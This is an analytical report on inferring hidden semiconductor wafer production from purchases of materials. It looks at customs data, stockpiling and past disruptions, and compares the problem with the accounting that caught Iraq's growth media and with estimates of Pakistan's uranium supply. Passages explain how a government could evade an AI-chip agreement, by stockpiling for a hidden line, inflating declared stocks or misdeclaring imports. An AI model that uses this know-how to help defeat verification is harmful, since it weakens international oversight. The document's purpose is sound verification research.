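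Chip resist seems to cost about ten times as much. 石燕红 cites an estimate by the research firm TECHCET of about $3.3 billion for the world chip resist market in 2025. If 119 million wafers took 40 ml each, fabs used about 4,750 tonnes, at an average of nearly $700 a kilogram. The price would be lower if fabs use more than 40 ml per wafer, but the gap is large enough to support the conclusion that most of the imported weight isn't chip resist.

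Comparing values gives a firmer limit because it requires no assumption about use per wafer. 石燕红 puts China's entire chip resist market at $771 million in 2024. Imports of photosensitive chemicals from Japan were running at about $1.3 billion a year. So even if Japan had supplied all of China's chip resist, about 40% of the value of those imports would have been other products.

Changes in value could still be a useful warning. Suppose ArF resist costs an illustrative $1,500 a kilogram and 13 tonnes a month stop arriving. The total weight of resist imports falls by 0.7%, too little to notice, but their value falls by about 18%. An analyst should watch the value of resist imports at least as closely as their weight.

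A price rise of about 22% would hide that fall. Japanese resist makers announced price increases in September 2026, according to 钛媒体's *海外光刻胶涨价潮起，国产验证周期从1-2年缩至6-12月*. A stronger yen or a shift towards expensive display materials could also raise the average price, even if the grades of chip resist stayed the same.

Between 2022 and 2024, China's dichlorosilane imports rose in weight but fell in value, so an analyst who tracked only value would have got the direction wrong. The figures come from a preliminary ruling by China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) on whether Japanese suppliers were selling the gas too cheaply. The price of Japanese dichlorosilane in China fell from 323 to 223 yuan a kilogram, while the weight of imports rose by 10%. Multiplying price by weight gives a 24% fall in value.

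Prices didn't reliably separate grades in that case either. Chinese producers charged less than Japanese ones throughout, yet the ministry treated their gases as equivalent and noted that several fabs bought both. Shin-Etsu and Air Liquide argued that their gas was purer and more reliable, but the ministry found that they had submitted no proof. The price difference might reflect quality, reputation or a new supplier's effort to win customers.

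Sales between related companies are a further problem because the group may set the declared price to suit itself. Air Liquide sold all its Japanese dichlorosilane for China through a Chinese affiliate, which repackaged it for customers. The ministry rejected the price between the two companies as unreliable, and customs officers would have recorded the same kind of price.

Regional data can help a little in identifying chip resist. 爱集微 reports that importers in Jiangsu and Guangdong each bought about $348 million of photosensitive chemicals from all countries in the first nine months of 2024, and importers in Shanghai $260 million. Expensive shipments to an area with many fabs and few display factories are more likely to be chip resist. But the figures reflect where the importer is registered, and a trading company in Shanghai can supply a fab anywhere in China.

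### Comparing the exporter's and importer's records

Every cross-border shipment should appear in both the exporting and the importing country's records. These paired records, called mirror statistics, often disagree by a wide margin, so they are a less reliable check on each other than they seem.

Total trade from Japan to China gives an idea of the usual gap between Japan's export figures and China's import figures. Xinhua's *Japan's imports from China set to hit record high in 2026* (2026) reports Japanese exports to China of 17.7 trillion yen in the first ten months of 2026, up 15%. That implies about 15.4 trillion yen in the same months of 2025, or roughly $103 billion at an assumed 149 yen to the dollar. Chinese customs recorded $133.7 billion of imports from Japan in those months, about 30% more, according to 对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室's *中日货物贸易月度监测报告（2025年1-10月）* (2025).

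Freight explains part of the gap. Japan values its exports before shipping, according to the notes to its Ministry of Finance's *Value of Exports and Imports May 2026 (Detailed Data)* (2026), while China includes freight and insurance in the value of its imports. If those costs added 5%, the gap would shrink to about 23%.

Much of the remainder probably comes from goods that travel through Hong Kong. *2016年中日贸易* (2017), by Japan's trade promotion agency JETRO, explains that Japan classifies exports by destination, while China classifies imports by where the goods were made. If a Japanese company sells resist to a Hong Kong distributor that sends it on to Shenzhen, Japan records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Japan. JETRO therefore uses Chinese import figures to measure Japan's exports to China. China's rule makes individual companies harder to study, though, because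 resist that a Japanese firm makes in South Korea counts as Korean.

Timing affects monthly comparisons more than annual ones. A shipment that leaves Japan on 30 May and clears Chinese customs on 3 June is counted in Japan's exports for May and China's imports for June. Over a year, most of these differences cancel, leaving only the change in the amount in transit between the start and end of the year.

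Japan and China may also classify resist under different customs codes. The Japan Tariff Association links the export code for sensitising emulsions, 3707.10, to item 7-19 of Japan's export control order, which seems to be the entry for resists. China puts photoresist under 3707.90. The same bottle could therefore leave Japan under one six-digit code and enter China under another, and comparing trade under either code alone would show a large false gap between Japan's exports and China's imports.

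The safest comparison uses the total weight under heading 3707, because that heading includes both codes, and weight is unaffected by exchange rates or freight costs. But the total also includes toner and film chemicals. If the two countries' weights normally differed by a steady 20%, a sudden widening to 40% would be worth investigating. The first explanations to check would be a new shipping route or a change of codes.

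### The dichlorosilane investigation

The ministry's ruling gives a volume for one chipmaking gas, which ordinary customs data do not. China opened the case in January 2026 at the request of a domestic producer, 唐山三孚电子材料 (Tangshan Sanfu Electronic Materials). The ministry acknowledged that it couldn't determine the volume from customs statistics, because code 28539090 covers several products. It also judged the Japanese exporters' figures incomplete, and used an industry research body's estimates, which Tangshan Sanfu had supplied.

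| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese demand (tonnes) | 333 | 340 | 446 | 245 |
| Imports from Japan (tonnes) | 265 | 237 | 293 | 146 |
| Chinese production (tonnes) | 19 | 98 | 140 | 74 |
| Japan's share of the market | 79.6% | 69.6% | 65.6% | 59.5% |

Data on the gas alone are far better than a customs total that mixes it with other chemicals. They show, for instance, that China's imports from Japan rose by 10% from 2022 to 2024 while its demand rose by 34%, so an analyst who used only the Japanese figures would have missed most of the growth.

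However, the source isn't neutral, because the applicant benefits if imports look large and cheap. The ministry explained only briefly why it accepted the estimates, and the case came during a political dispute between the two governments. The data end in June 2025, more than a year before publication, and such figures exist only for products that some company has complained about.

The ministry published the applicant's output as an index, with 2022 set to 100, to protect the company's business secrets. But it also published national production in kilograms and the applicant's share of it as a range for each period. Only a 2024 output between about 102 and 119 tonnes fits the index and all the ranges. The same method, applied to the company's sales index and market share, gives sales in China of 47 to 60 tonnes. The company therefore sold only about half of that year's output in China, and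 the ruling mentions a large build-up of stock. An analyst who counted Chinese production as consumption would have overestimated how much gas the fabs used.

The demand figure of 446 tonnes of dichlorosilane is enough for about 46 million wafers at the 9.8 g per wafer that Boyd gives for 65 nm logic. At her 3.3 g for 45 nm, it is enough for 135 million, more than the world makes in a year. Buyers also use some dichlorosilane to make other chemicals, so not all of it reaches a wafer as gas. Even if the volume were known exactly, the wafer count would be uncertain by a factor of three until someone measured how much Chinese fabs use per wafer.

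The duties will make later import figures harder to interpret. Since 8 September 2026, importers of Japanese dichlorosilane have had to leave cash deposits of up to 99.2% of a shipment's value with Chinese customs, pending a final decision, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports of key chipmaking material* (2026). The top rate applies to Shin-Etsu and most other producers, while the rate for Denal Silane, which makes the gas that Air Liquide sells, is 80.8%.

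Buyers may switch to Chinese or other foreign producers, so a fall in imports from Japan won't necessarily mean fewer wafers. Some of the early drop could also be due to fabs buying extra before September.

The deposits also give importers a reason to change what they declare. Because the deposit is a percentage of the value, declaring a lower price would reduce the payment and lower the unit price in the data without any change in quality. A dishonest importer could also name another country of origin, which would shift tonnage from Japan to a third country in China's records. If the importer instead described the gas as another product under 28539090, dichlorosilane would seem to disappear from the code, but the code's total would stay the same.

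## Stockpiling and what supply disruptions revealed about it

Fabs that bought extra dichlorosilane before China's deposits took effect in September 2026 would have seemed to be making more wafers that summer than they were. A fab may store material for weeks or years before using it. This delay hardly affects an estimate covering several years, but it can be the largest source of error in an estimate for a single month.

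### How stocks distort the count

If an analyst treats purchases as consumption, the error is:

relative error = increase in stock ÷ consumption

If a fab buys fifteen months' supply in a year but uses only twelve, an estimate based on its purchases would overstate its wafer output by 25%. The percentage would be very different if the same three-month surplus were built up over a shorter or longer period.

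| Period | Months' supply used | Months' supply bought | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3 | 6 | 100% |
| One year | 12 | 15 | 25% |
| Two years | 24 | 27 | 12.5% |
| Five years | 60 | 63 | 5% |

The error changes sign when the fab runs down its stock. If the fab buys fifteen months' supply one year and nine the next, while using twelve each year, its purchases fall by 40% with no change in output. This makes year-on-year comparisons, otherwise the best use of purchase records, less reliable.

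Stocks also determine how long a fab can keep working when a supplier fails:

months until the stock runs out = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly deliveries)

All the quantities are in months of normal use. A three-month stock lasts three months if deliveries stop, six if half of them continue, and a year if three-quarters do.

### What keeps and what spoils

The shelf lives here are rules of thumb. Shelf life varies by product, so an analyst making a real estimate would need the expiry date on the supplier's certificate.

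Photoresist spoils because its ingredients slowly react with one another and form particles. Makers commonly guarantee it for six months to a year in cold storage. Slurry also lasts roughly six months to a year, because its abrasive settles and clumps. Freezing can ruin it, and once a fab has mixed in an oxidiser such as hydrogen peroxide, it may last only days.

Many gases keep far longer than resist and slurry. Neon and argon do not decay, and nitrogen trifluoride and carbon tetrafluoride are stable for years in a sound cylinder. Tungsten hexafluoride and hydrogen fluoride are harder to store because they react with moisture and can pick up metal from the container, so suppliers may guarantee their purity for only a year or two. A country could therefore stockpile neon and nitrogen trifluoride, the main cleaning gas, for years and corrosive gases for a shorter time, but it would have to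 keep replacing its resist and slurry.

A short shelf life limits how much stockpiling can distort an estimate of wafer output. If resist lasts six months, a fab working at a steady rate can't hold more than six months' usable supply. Changes in its stock can then distort a one-year estimate by at most 50%, and a five-year estimate by at most 10%. With a twelve-month shelf life, the limits are 100% and 20%.

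These limits assume that the fab uses nothing past its expiry date and throws nothing away. The date only marks the end of a guarantee, so a fab short of resist could test old stock and use whatever still worked. A fab that overbuys and discards the excess creates the opposite error, because its purchases include resist that never coats a wafer.

### Japan's controls on South Korea in 2019

On 1 July 2019, Japan announced tighter controls on sales of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. From 4 July, exporters needed a separate licence for each contract. Fabs use hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning. In 2018, Japan supplied 32% of Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports by value, and China supplied 63%.

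Japan's Finance Ministry publishes monthly trade figures. The Japan Times (2019) reported the figure for July, and a later Japan Times report (2019) gave those for August and September. WTO Center, a Vietnamese trade site, carried November's figure, and Kwon reported December's in *Japan's Exports of Hydrogen Fluoride to Korea Soared 838 Times*. The weights for June and November follow from the percentage changes and multiples in those reports.

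| Month in 2019 | Hydrogen fluoride, Japan to Korea (tonnes) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| June | about 2,940 | – |
| July | 479 | – |
| August | 0 | 0 |
| September | – | ¥3.72 million |
| November | about 1 | ¥46.93 million |
| December | 794 | – |

Exports in July 2018 were about 2,720 tonnes, so the June 2019 figure looks close to normal. Korean buyers don't seem to have stocked up just before the announcement.

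The tonne of hydrogen fluoride that arrived in November cost about ¥50,000 a kilogram, more than 200 times the 2018 average. It was probably the purest gas, since BloombergQuint's *Japan Delays Export of Key Chipmaking Material to South Korea* reports that Japan approved some hydrogen fluoride exports but held back the liquid. Because the price was so high, the value of shipments fell less than their weight. Value was down 93.5% from a year earlier, while weight fell almost to zero.

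The Japan News' *South Korean firms suddenly scrambling* (2019) found no noticeable effect on production one month into the disruption of Japanese shipments. Chipmakers reportedly had enough reserves for a short interruption and were trying to add to them. An analyst who estimated Korean output from Japanese shipments alone would therefore have wrongly concluded that the fabs stopped in August.

Korean firms probably did not get through the following year on reserves alone. In *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, Makioka and Zhang (2024) compared hydrogen fluoride with other products and trading partners, and estimate that Japanese exports of it to Korea fell by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019. The value of Korea's total imports of it changed little because Korean firms were switching suppliers.

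An earlier version of the study, Makioka and Zhang (2023), estimates that Japanese exports to Korea fell by an average of 87.9% by value over the period to May 2021. It also estimates that Korea's imports rose by 144% from Taiwan, 282% from the United States and about 7% from China. Applied to 2018 trade, those percentages imply that Korea lost roughly $64 million a year in imports from Japan and gained $25 million from the other three. Less than $2 million of that gain came from the United States, because it had sold Korea so little before. Some of the American supply may have come from Japan, since Japan's exports to the United States nearly doubled.

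That leaves a gap of about $39 million, or 17% of Korea's total imports. The study's estimates for total imports are imprecise and might not show a fall of that size. Domestic production is a better explanation for 2020 than stocks, though stocks could have filled the gap for a while. Korean firms expanded their plants, one had developed a way to mass-produce high-purity hydrogen fluoride by January 2020, and Samsung had begun using domestic supplies by September. ETNews reports that imports from Japan fell from $36.33 million in 2019 to $9.38 million in 2020. Fabs may also have used less per wafer, but trade data can't measure that.

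Resist imports followed a different pattern because the controls covered only EUV resist and a few other types, which made up less than 1% of the customs category by weight. Imports from Japan jumped in July 2019, probably because of last-minute buying, then dipped for several months before recovering. Samsung also began buying EUV resist from a Belgian joint venture between JSR and imec.

Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of Korea's resist imports from Belgium rose by 947.5% in the third quarter, mostly because the price per kilogram rose. Relative to 2018 trade, that is about $3 million more a month. If all of the extra money was spent on EUV resist at roughly $4,000 a kilogram, it would have bought about 760 kg a month, enough for 1.5 million coats at 0.5 ml each. That is a lot for a process Samsung had only recently put into production, so some of the resist may have been stored.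 Fluorinated polyimide imports showed no clear change.

Korean chip output probably stayed steady in the first months, but the evidence for later months is weaker. The quantity of chips Korea exported fell relative to other goods in the last quarter of 2019. Demand for memory chips was weak at the time, and Makioka and Zhang do not treat the fall as conclusive evidence of a shortage. Exports are also an imperfect measure of wafer output, because chipmakers can sell from stock or hold chips back.

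Even so, Japanese shipments fell from nearly 3,000 tonnes a month to zero without visibly interrupting chipmaking. A monthly estimate based on one exporting country's data could therefore have been wrong by almost 100%. Counting imports from every country would have removed much of that error, but not the part due to stocks or Korean production. Estimates for periods shorter than a year are not very reliable unless the analyst knows how much was in storage.

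### Ukrainian neon in 2022

The krypton-fluoride and argon-fluoride lasers in lithography machines are filled mostly with neon, which EUV machines do not need. Fabs replace the gas as it becomes contaminated, so neon use depends on how heavily they run the lasers and how carefully they manage the gas.

Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, made 45% to 54% of the world's chip-grade neon, according to TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world’s chip supplies* (2022). Both had stopped production by 11 March 2022, about two weeks after Russia invaded. SPIE, the optics society, reports that in mid-2022 Russia announced limits on its exports of such gases.

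*Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)*, a 2022 briefing by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), gives estimates of chipmakers' neon stocks ranging from one to twelve months' use. If a fab lost half its supply and changed nothing else, one month's stock would last two months and twelve months' stock would last two years. Tom's Hardware's *Micron* quotes the company's chief executive as saying that only a small part of its noble gases came from Ukraine and that it carried a large inventory.

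Neon had also run short after Russia occupied Crimea in 2014, and prices rose by more than 600%, according to the US International Trade Commission. Laser makers responded by changing the control software and recycling the gas, which cut the neon needed by 25% to 70%. An analyst who still used the old figure for neon per wafer would have underestimated output by the same percentages.

A saving like that can matter more than the stock. A fab with three months' neon and half its normal deliveries can keep running for six months. If it cuts its neon use by 25%, it can keep running for a year, and if it cuts its use by half, it never runs out. But many lasers already had these improvements by 2022, so the remaining savings may have been smaller.

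JRC expected extra capacity at air-separation plants to take one to three years, and approval of a new gas source to take from several months to more than a year. But a plant with enough capacity for 16% of South Korea's neon demand was already due to open there in 2022. Russia and Ukraine had supplied 34% of the country's neon imports by value. If imports met nearly all its demand, the new plant would have covered almost half the loss, and an 18% cut in use could have covered the rest.

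Korea would be the best place to test this. JRC found that Korea was the only major importer to publish separate figures for neon, krypton and xenon, which the international trade code combines with helium. A proper test would compare Korea's monthly neon imports with its fabs' stocks and wafer output, but only the import figures are public.

Korean chip production fell in August 2022 at the fastest rate in 13 years and 8 months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Production Declines for Second Month*. That is weak evidence of a neon shortage, because demand for memory chips was also falling that summer. The neon episode is therefore better evidence of how fabs can adapt than of how steady their output was.

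Even the normal level of neon use is uncertain. TechCentral's report puts consumption for chipmaking at about 540 tonnes worldwide. The JRC briefing cites an estimate of 360 million litres of purified neon for all uses in 2017, which weighs only about 320 tonnes. SPIE's figures for Ingas and Cryoin total 300 to 420 million litres a year, so those two companies alone could have matched the estimated world total. The 2017 estimate is probably too low, and dividing it by the world's wafer output would understate neon use per wafer.

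### Tungsten in 2026

The shortage of tungsten hexafluoride began further up the supply chain. China produces most of the world's tungsten and restricts its export. In April 2026, Japan's tungsten imports from China were 50% below their 2025 monthly average, according to Ma (2026), in *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?*

Two Japanese gas makers warned Samsung and other customers that supplies might fail. 赵 (2026), in *日本两厂7月停产在即，芯片制造关键气体六氟化钨价格暴涨200%*, identified them as Kanto Denka and Central Glass and expected their stocks to last only until May or June. 赵 described the halt planned for July as permanent, while Ma described it as a suspension. A fab can use stored gas to get through a suspension, but it has to find another supplier if the halt is permanent.

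A fall in tungsten imports takes time to affect wafer output, because the gas maker can use up its tungsten powder and then its finished gas, after which the fab can use its own cylinders. An estimate of Japanese or Korean wafer output from April's tungsten imports would not have accounted for these stocks. Most tungsten also goes into other products, such as cutting tools, so gas makers may be able to outbid those buyers when supply is short.

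The two companies could make 2,000 to 2,200 tonnes of the gas a year, about a quarter of world output. 赵 reports that new capacity usually takes 18 to 24 months to build and qualify. To cover the loss of a quarter of supply for that long, chipmakers would need stocks equal to 4.5 to 6 months of normal use. They probably had less, since Liang (2026), in *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock*, describes low inventories across the industry in June. Their other options were to buy from Korean and Chinese producers, waste less gas, switch some layers to molybdenum, or make fewer wafers.

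Prices rose so fast that import values became a poor guide to quantities. Ma gives a price of more than 1,700 yuan a kilogram in June, triple that of a year earlier. A fab that bought half as much gas at three times the price would have spent 50% more, so an analyst tracking value would have seen growth. Monthly prices were also erratic. According to 赵, the average price in Chinese customs data rose 204% between March and April, to about $150 a kilogram, but was only 28% higher in April than a year earlier. March's price must have been unusually low, perhaps because of old contracts or a different mix of grades.

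Liu (2026), in *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands*, reports that memory makers' new capacity in South Korea, the United States and China was still driving up demand for the gas in September. That makes a general collapse in production unlikely, but gas demand does not directly measure wafer output, so the effect on output is still unknown. If Korean fabs did keep working, falling imports from Japan would reflect a change of supplier more than a loss of production.

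The shortage also produced an estimate of tungsten hexafluoride use per wafer. 赵 puts world production at 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year, or roughly 67 to 76 g for each of about 119 million 300 mm wafer equivalents. That is over twice Boyd's figure for a 45 nm logic wafer. The average includes tungsten-heavy 3D NAND, and some of the gas may have gone into stock or other uses. But it suggests that tools waste a great deal of gas, and that Boyd's high tungsten figures may be more plausible than the chemistry implied.

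### Stockpiling before an agreement

During these disruptions, companies were trying to keep legitimate production going. A government that expected limits on AI chips could instead stockpile materials before they took effect, then use them to make wafers that could not be detected from later purchases.

A stockpile for one hidden production line would be inconspicuous, unlike one for a whole chip industry. The table shows what a line making 10,000 advanced wafers a month would need for a year. It uses figures from earlier sections, which are 80 photoresist coats of 0.5 ml per wafer, Benner's slurry use and Boyd's gas use. The gas figures are for 45 nm wafers, so an advanced line may need considerably more gas.

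| Material | Amount for 120,000 wafers | Can it wait for years? |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 4,800 litres | No |
| Slurry | about 1.5 million litres | No |
| Nitrogen trifluoride | 21 tonnes | Yes |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | 3.7 tonnes | Perhaps |

The resist would fit in a cold room. The slurry would fill more than half an Olympic swimming pool, though it would take somewhat less space as concentrate. A modest warehouse could hold the nitrogen trifluoride in about 420 cylinders of 50 kg each. In the earlier example, such a line used 1.8% of the country's resist. If its share of gas was similar, stockpiling a year's supply over two years would raise national gas purchases by 0.9%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

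Resist is therefore the weak point in such a plan, because the hidden line would need fresh supplies after a year or so, even if its gas lasted much longer. A country with its own resist makers could get around this by storing the raw ingredients, some of which keep longer than the finished liquid, and mixing them as needed. That would be hardest for the most advanced resists, which Chinese makers have only begun to produce.

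An inventory on the day an agreement starts would remove much of the uncertainty about legal stocks. If a fab declares six months' supply and inspectors can measure it to within 10%, the error is up to 0.6 months' supply, or 5% of the first year's use. Inspectors would have to count stocks in distributors' warehouses, gas makers' depots and transit as well as at the fabs. They would also have to count everything at about the same time, or the owner could move cylinders between sites and have them counted twice. An inflated opening stock would help the owner hide later secret purchases, because wafers made with those purchases would appear to have used up declared stock.

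If a country had a year's supply for its entire industry in a warehouse that inspectors didn't know about, it could in principle buy nothing in the first year and keep every fab running. Total purchases over five years would still miss 20% of consumption, and over ten years they would miss 10%. Waiting longer reduces this error, but a hidden line making 10,000 wafers a month would have finished 600,000 by the end of the fifth year.

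Purchases made before the agreement may give better warning. A fab that makes more wafers needs more resist, gas and slurry, whereas a fab building a long-term reserve has little reason to buy extra resist that will expire. If purchases of nitrogen trifluoride rise by 25% over two years while resist and slurry stay flat, stockpiling is one likely explanation. Taller memory stacks or more frequent chamber cleaning could produce the same pattern, so inspectors would need to see the storage records. Even a confirmed reserve might have an innocent purpose, since Korean firms began building stocks in 2019 because they feared losing their suppliers.

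## Past attempts to infer hidden production from purchased inputs

No published case describes anyone using a fab's purchases to catch it hiding wafer output. The closest precedents come from weapons programmes. UN inspectors used records of imported bacterial growth media to challenge Iraq's denial that it had made biological weapons, and researchers have used Pakistan's uranium supply to estimate the maximum amount of bomb material it could have produced.

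### Iraq's growth media

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological weapons, and a UN Special Commission checked whether it had complied. Iraq said it had never had such weapons, only a research programme with ten staff. But growing bacteria in bulk takes large amounts of growth media, the nutrients that hospital laboratories use in small amounts to identify infections.

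According to the Middle East Policy Council, the inspectors' first breakthrough came in late 1994, when they discovered that an Iraqi government import agency had bought growth media. The UN history *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) lists information from Iraq's former suppliers among the evidence the Commission had collected by 1995.

The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (April 1995) reports that the agency imported nearly 39 tonnes of media in 1988 and that the Commission accounted for about 22 tonnes, still in storage. About 17 tonnes, or 44% of the total, were missing.

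Iraq said the agency had mistakenly bought far too much for hospitals. It claimed that the missing 17 tonnes had been sent to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it and the paperwork after the war. But Iraq's own figures put hospital use at under 200 kg a year. At that rate, 39 tonnes would have lasted at least 195 years, while the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years.

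Other details counted against the story. Hospitals normally buy media in packs of 1 kg or less, because opened media spoil quickly, but these shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The health ministry kept placing its usual small orders, including one for kilograms of two media that the agency had bought by the tonne a few months earlier. Nobody resupplied the hospitals that had supposedly lost their stocks. Iraq also admitted that it had "recreated" documents it had presented as proof of delivery.

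The Commission concluded there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of the media to make biological weapons agents. Its other reasons for suspicion included Iraq's purchases of filling machines and the design of Al Hakam, a factory that Iraq said made animal feed.

Iraq's story then changed twice in seven weeks, as a second United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), from October, describes:

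| Date in 1995 | What Iraq said |
|---|---|
| 1 July | It had produced two agents in bulk at Al Hakam but had not put them in weapons. |
| 4 August | It gave a written account that still denied making weapons. |
| 17 August | It withdrew that account and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. |

Iraq went on to declare at least 19,000 litres of botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of anthrax.

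The supplier records probably did much to bring about Iraq's July admission, although Iraq also hoped that cooperation would get sanctions lifted. They had less influence on the August admission, which came ten days after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk. Purchases of growth media could show that Iraq had probably grown bacteria, but not what it had done with them.

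Even so, the records exposed a false declaration that inspectors had failed to disprove when they visited Al Hakam in 1991 and took it for a civilian plant. Iraq had hidden the factory's purchases by placing contracts through other organisations, according to the United Nations (2005), but the transactions remained in the sellers' books.

The August account also shows how a suspect can exploit a mass balance. The inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for agent production and media use to explain the missing 17 tonnes. Iraq knew the size of the gap because the Commission had published it. Inspectors checking a fab should ideally get its declared wafer output and material use per wafer before revealing what its suppliers had reported.

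### What the missing media did not prove

Even after the new admissions, the Commission said in January 1999 that it could not draw up a biological material balance because there was "no firm basis for either side" of one (United Nations, 1999). It did not know exactly how much growth media Iraq had acquired, and Iraq had few records of what it had used or destroyed.

The Commission nevertheless estimated how much undeclared agent the missing media could have produced if all of it had been used. For anthrax, the range was 6,000 to 16,000 litres. The estimate did not show whether any anthrax still existed.

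In a working document dated 6 March 2003, the Commission's successor, UNMOVIC, put total media imports at about 43 tonnes and found that the overall account balanced to within a few percent. That was much better than the 44% gap of 1995, but it could not rule out hidden production, because Iraq could have made another 7,000 litres of anthrax with only 140 kg of one ingredient, or 0.3% of the imports. Iraq had declared 167 kg of that ingredient lost or stolen, and the Commission had supervised the destruction of about 1,400 kg of unidentified media. UNMOVIC concluded that further work was unlikely to make the ingredient's account more precise.

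Accounting for growth media was more useful for botulinum toxin than for anthrax, where it could not rule out extra production. Iraq's fermenters could have made 7,000 litres more botulinum toxin than Iraq declared, but UNMOVIC thought this unlikely because too little of the necessary media was missing.

UNMOVIC still reached a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had survived, but missing media played only a small part in that conclusion. UNMOVIC had information that Iraq had moved anthrax away from Al Hakam during the war. Iraq claimed that it destroyed the anthrax at Al Hakam in July 1991, but UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq would have brought it back there when inspectors might arrive at any time.

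In December 2002 the US State Department said that Iraq had not accounted for at least 2,160 kg of growth media, about 5% of what it had imported. The following month, the White House press secretary cited inspectors' estimates of what Iraq had probably produced and described the result as a massive stockpile, treating possible past production as a present stock.

After the invasion, the CIA-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq's capability in weapons of mass destruction was "essentially destroyed in 1991". The Washington Times (2005) reported that Rihab Taha, the head of the anthrax programme, told interrogators her team had dumped its anthrax that year almost at the gates of one of Saddam Hussein's palaces. She said they had never told the inspectors because they feared Saddam's anger. If her account is true, UNMOVIC was right to disbelieve Iraq's account of the destruction but wrong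 to presume that the anthrax had survived.

A former member of the programme told the Iraq Survey Group that about 550 kg of the growth media declared "lost" went into making undeclared anthrax before the 1991 war. That is one person's account, but it fits the view that Iraq had understated its production. The missing media may therefore have been evidence that Iraq lied about its past production, but not that it had weapons in 2003.

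A gap in a fab's resist account could have the same explanations. The fab might have made secret wafers, thrown away expired bottles without recording them, or lied about them to hide an embarrassing mistake. An inspector would need evidence of the wafers themselves, such as chips in use or a production line at an undeclared site.

### Pakistan's uranium balance

Pakistan publishes almost nothing about its production of material for nuclear weapons. Mian, Nayyar and Rajaraman (2009), in *Exploring Uranium Resource Constraints on Fissile Material Production in Pakistan*, therefore started from the uranium it could mine. International controls had kept it from importing uranium for weapons for decades, so over any period:

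uranium mined + opening stock = feed for enrichment + reactor fuel + closing stock

Enriching uranium for a bomb raises its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.71% to about 90%. The leftover uranium, called tails, still contains some uranium-235. Reactors fuelled with natural uranium provide a second route to a bomb by turning some of the uranium into plutonium.

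Mian and colleagues based their supply figures on international estimates that Pakistan produced about 23 tonnes of uranium a year for most of the 1980s and 1990s and 40 tonnes a year from 2003. They rejected a later revision that raised the total through 2003 by 130 tonnes, or 22%, because Pakistani reports did not support the higher early production.

To estimate demand, they assumed that each of three plutonium reactors at Khushab had a thermal power of 50 megawatts and ran at 70% of capacity. Each would need about 13 tonnes of uranium a year and produce 11.5 kg of plutonium. Together, the reactors would use 39 of the 40 tonnes.

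The feed that an enrichment plant needs for each kilogram of product is:

feed ÷ product = (product share − tails share) ÷ (feed share − tails share)

Producing 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 takes 218 kg of natural uranium if the tails, the depleted uranium left over, contain 0.3% uranium-235. If the tails contain 0.1%, it takes only 147 kg, but the centrifuges have to do about 50% more work.

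Nobody outside Pakistan knew its enrichment capacity, so they tested four possibilities, measured in separative work units (SWU), the standard unit of enrichment effort.

| Capacity from 1999 (SWU a year) | Natural uranium needed for enrichment (tonnes a year) | When the supply for enrichment first runs short |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 17 | about 2024 |
| 30,000 | 34 | 2011 |
| 45,000 | 51 | 2005 |
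| 75,000 | 85 | about 2002 |

A plant that ran short of natural uranium could re-enrich its tails or use uranium recovered from spent reactor fuel. Both contain less uranium-235 than natural uranium, so the same centrifuges would produce less. The largest plant could make 389 kg of bomb-grade uranium a year from natural uranium but only 150 kg from tails.

Mian and colleagues projected that by 2020 Pakistan could have 2,500 to 6,000 kg of highly enriched uranium and about 450 kg of plutonium. The highest of their four cases has five times the capacity of the lowest but yields only 2.4 times as much highly enriched uranium, partly because uranium is scarce and partly because all four cases share the same production before 1999.

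They also assumed that Pakistan's civilian reactor near Karachi, which needed about 5 tonnes of uranium a year, ran largely on imported uranium under international inspection. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), this stock had probably run out. If so, the reactor would depend on domestic uranium and use about an eighth of the 40 tonnes.

### Why a scarce input sets a ceiling

A country cannot make more than its scarcest input allows, but it can make less. It may store the input, waste it, or lack the machines to use it. The calculation therefore has the form:

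maximum output = total supply ÷ smallest possible use per unit

If Pakistan put all 40 tonnes of its uranium into enrichment, it could make about 183 kg of bomb-grade uranium a year with tails at 0.3%, or about 272 kg at 0.1%. These figures are upper limits and don't show whether it made any. An estimate of actual output would divide the amount of uranium the country consumed by the amount it actually used per unit of output. An upper limit can still rule out other estimates that require more uranium than the country had.

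In *Uranium constraints in Pakistan*, Sundaresan and Ashok (2018) argued that most assessments of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal ignored the limit set by its uranium supply, and that a shortage had almost halted the arsenal's growth. Down To Earth contrasts this with an American estimate of 204 to 306 weapons in 2014. Sundaresan and Ashok replied that anyone proposing a larger arsenal should explain where the uranium came from.

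Reusing uranium is one possible answer. Mian and colleagues had already calculated that Pakistan could put its 40 tonnes through the Khushab reactors first and then enrich the uranium recovered from the spent fuel. That would yield 35 kg of plutonium and 140 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. An analyst who assumed that each tonne could serve only one purpose would have set the ceiling on production too low. *Plutonium Production under Uranium Constraint* (Branger, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) also finds that recycling can ease a shortage.

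The latest revision, *Assessing Pakistan's Fissile Material Production* (Schalz, Branger and colleagues, 2024), combines simulations of the reactors and fuel cycle with a statistical framework. By then Pakistan had built a fourth plutonium reactor. Schalz and colleagues conclude that Pakistan could not make both highly enriched uranium and plutonium if it used its uranium only once, and could sustain enrichment only by recycling. They estimate 3,090 to 5,540 kg of highly enriched uranium and 370 to 660 kg of plutonium by the end of 2022.

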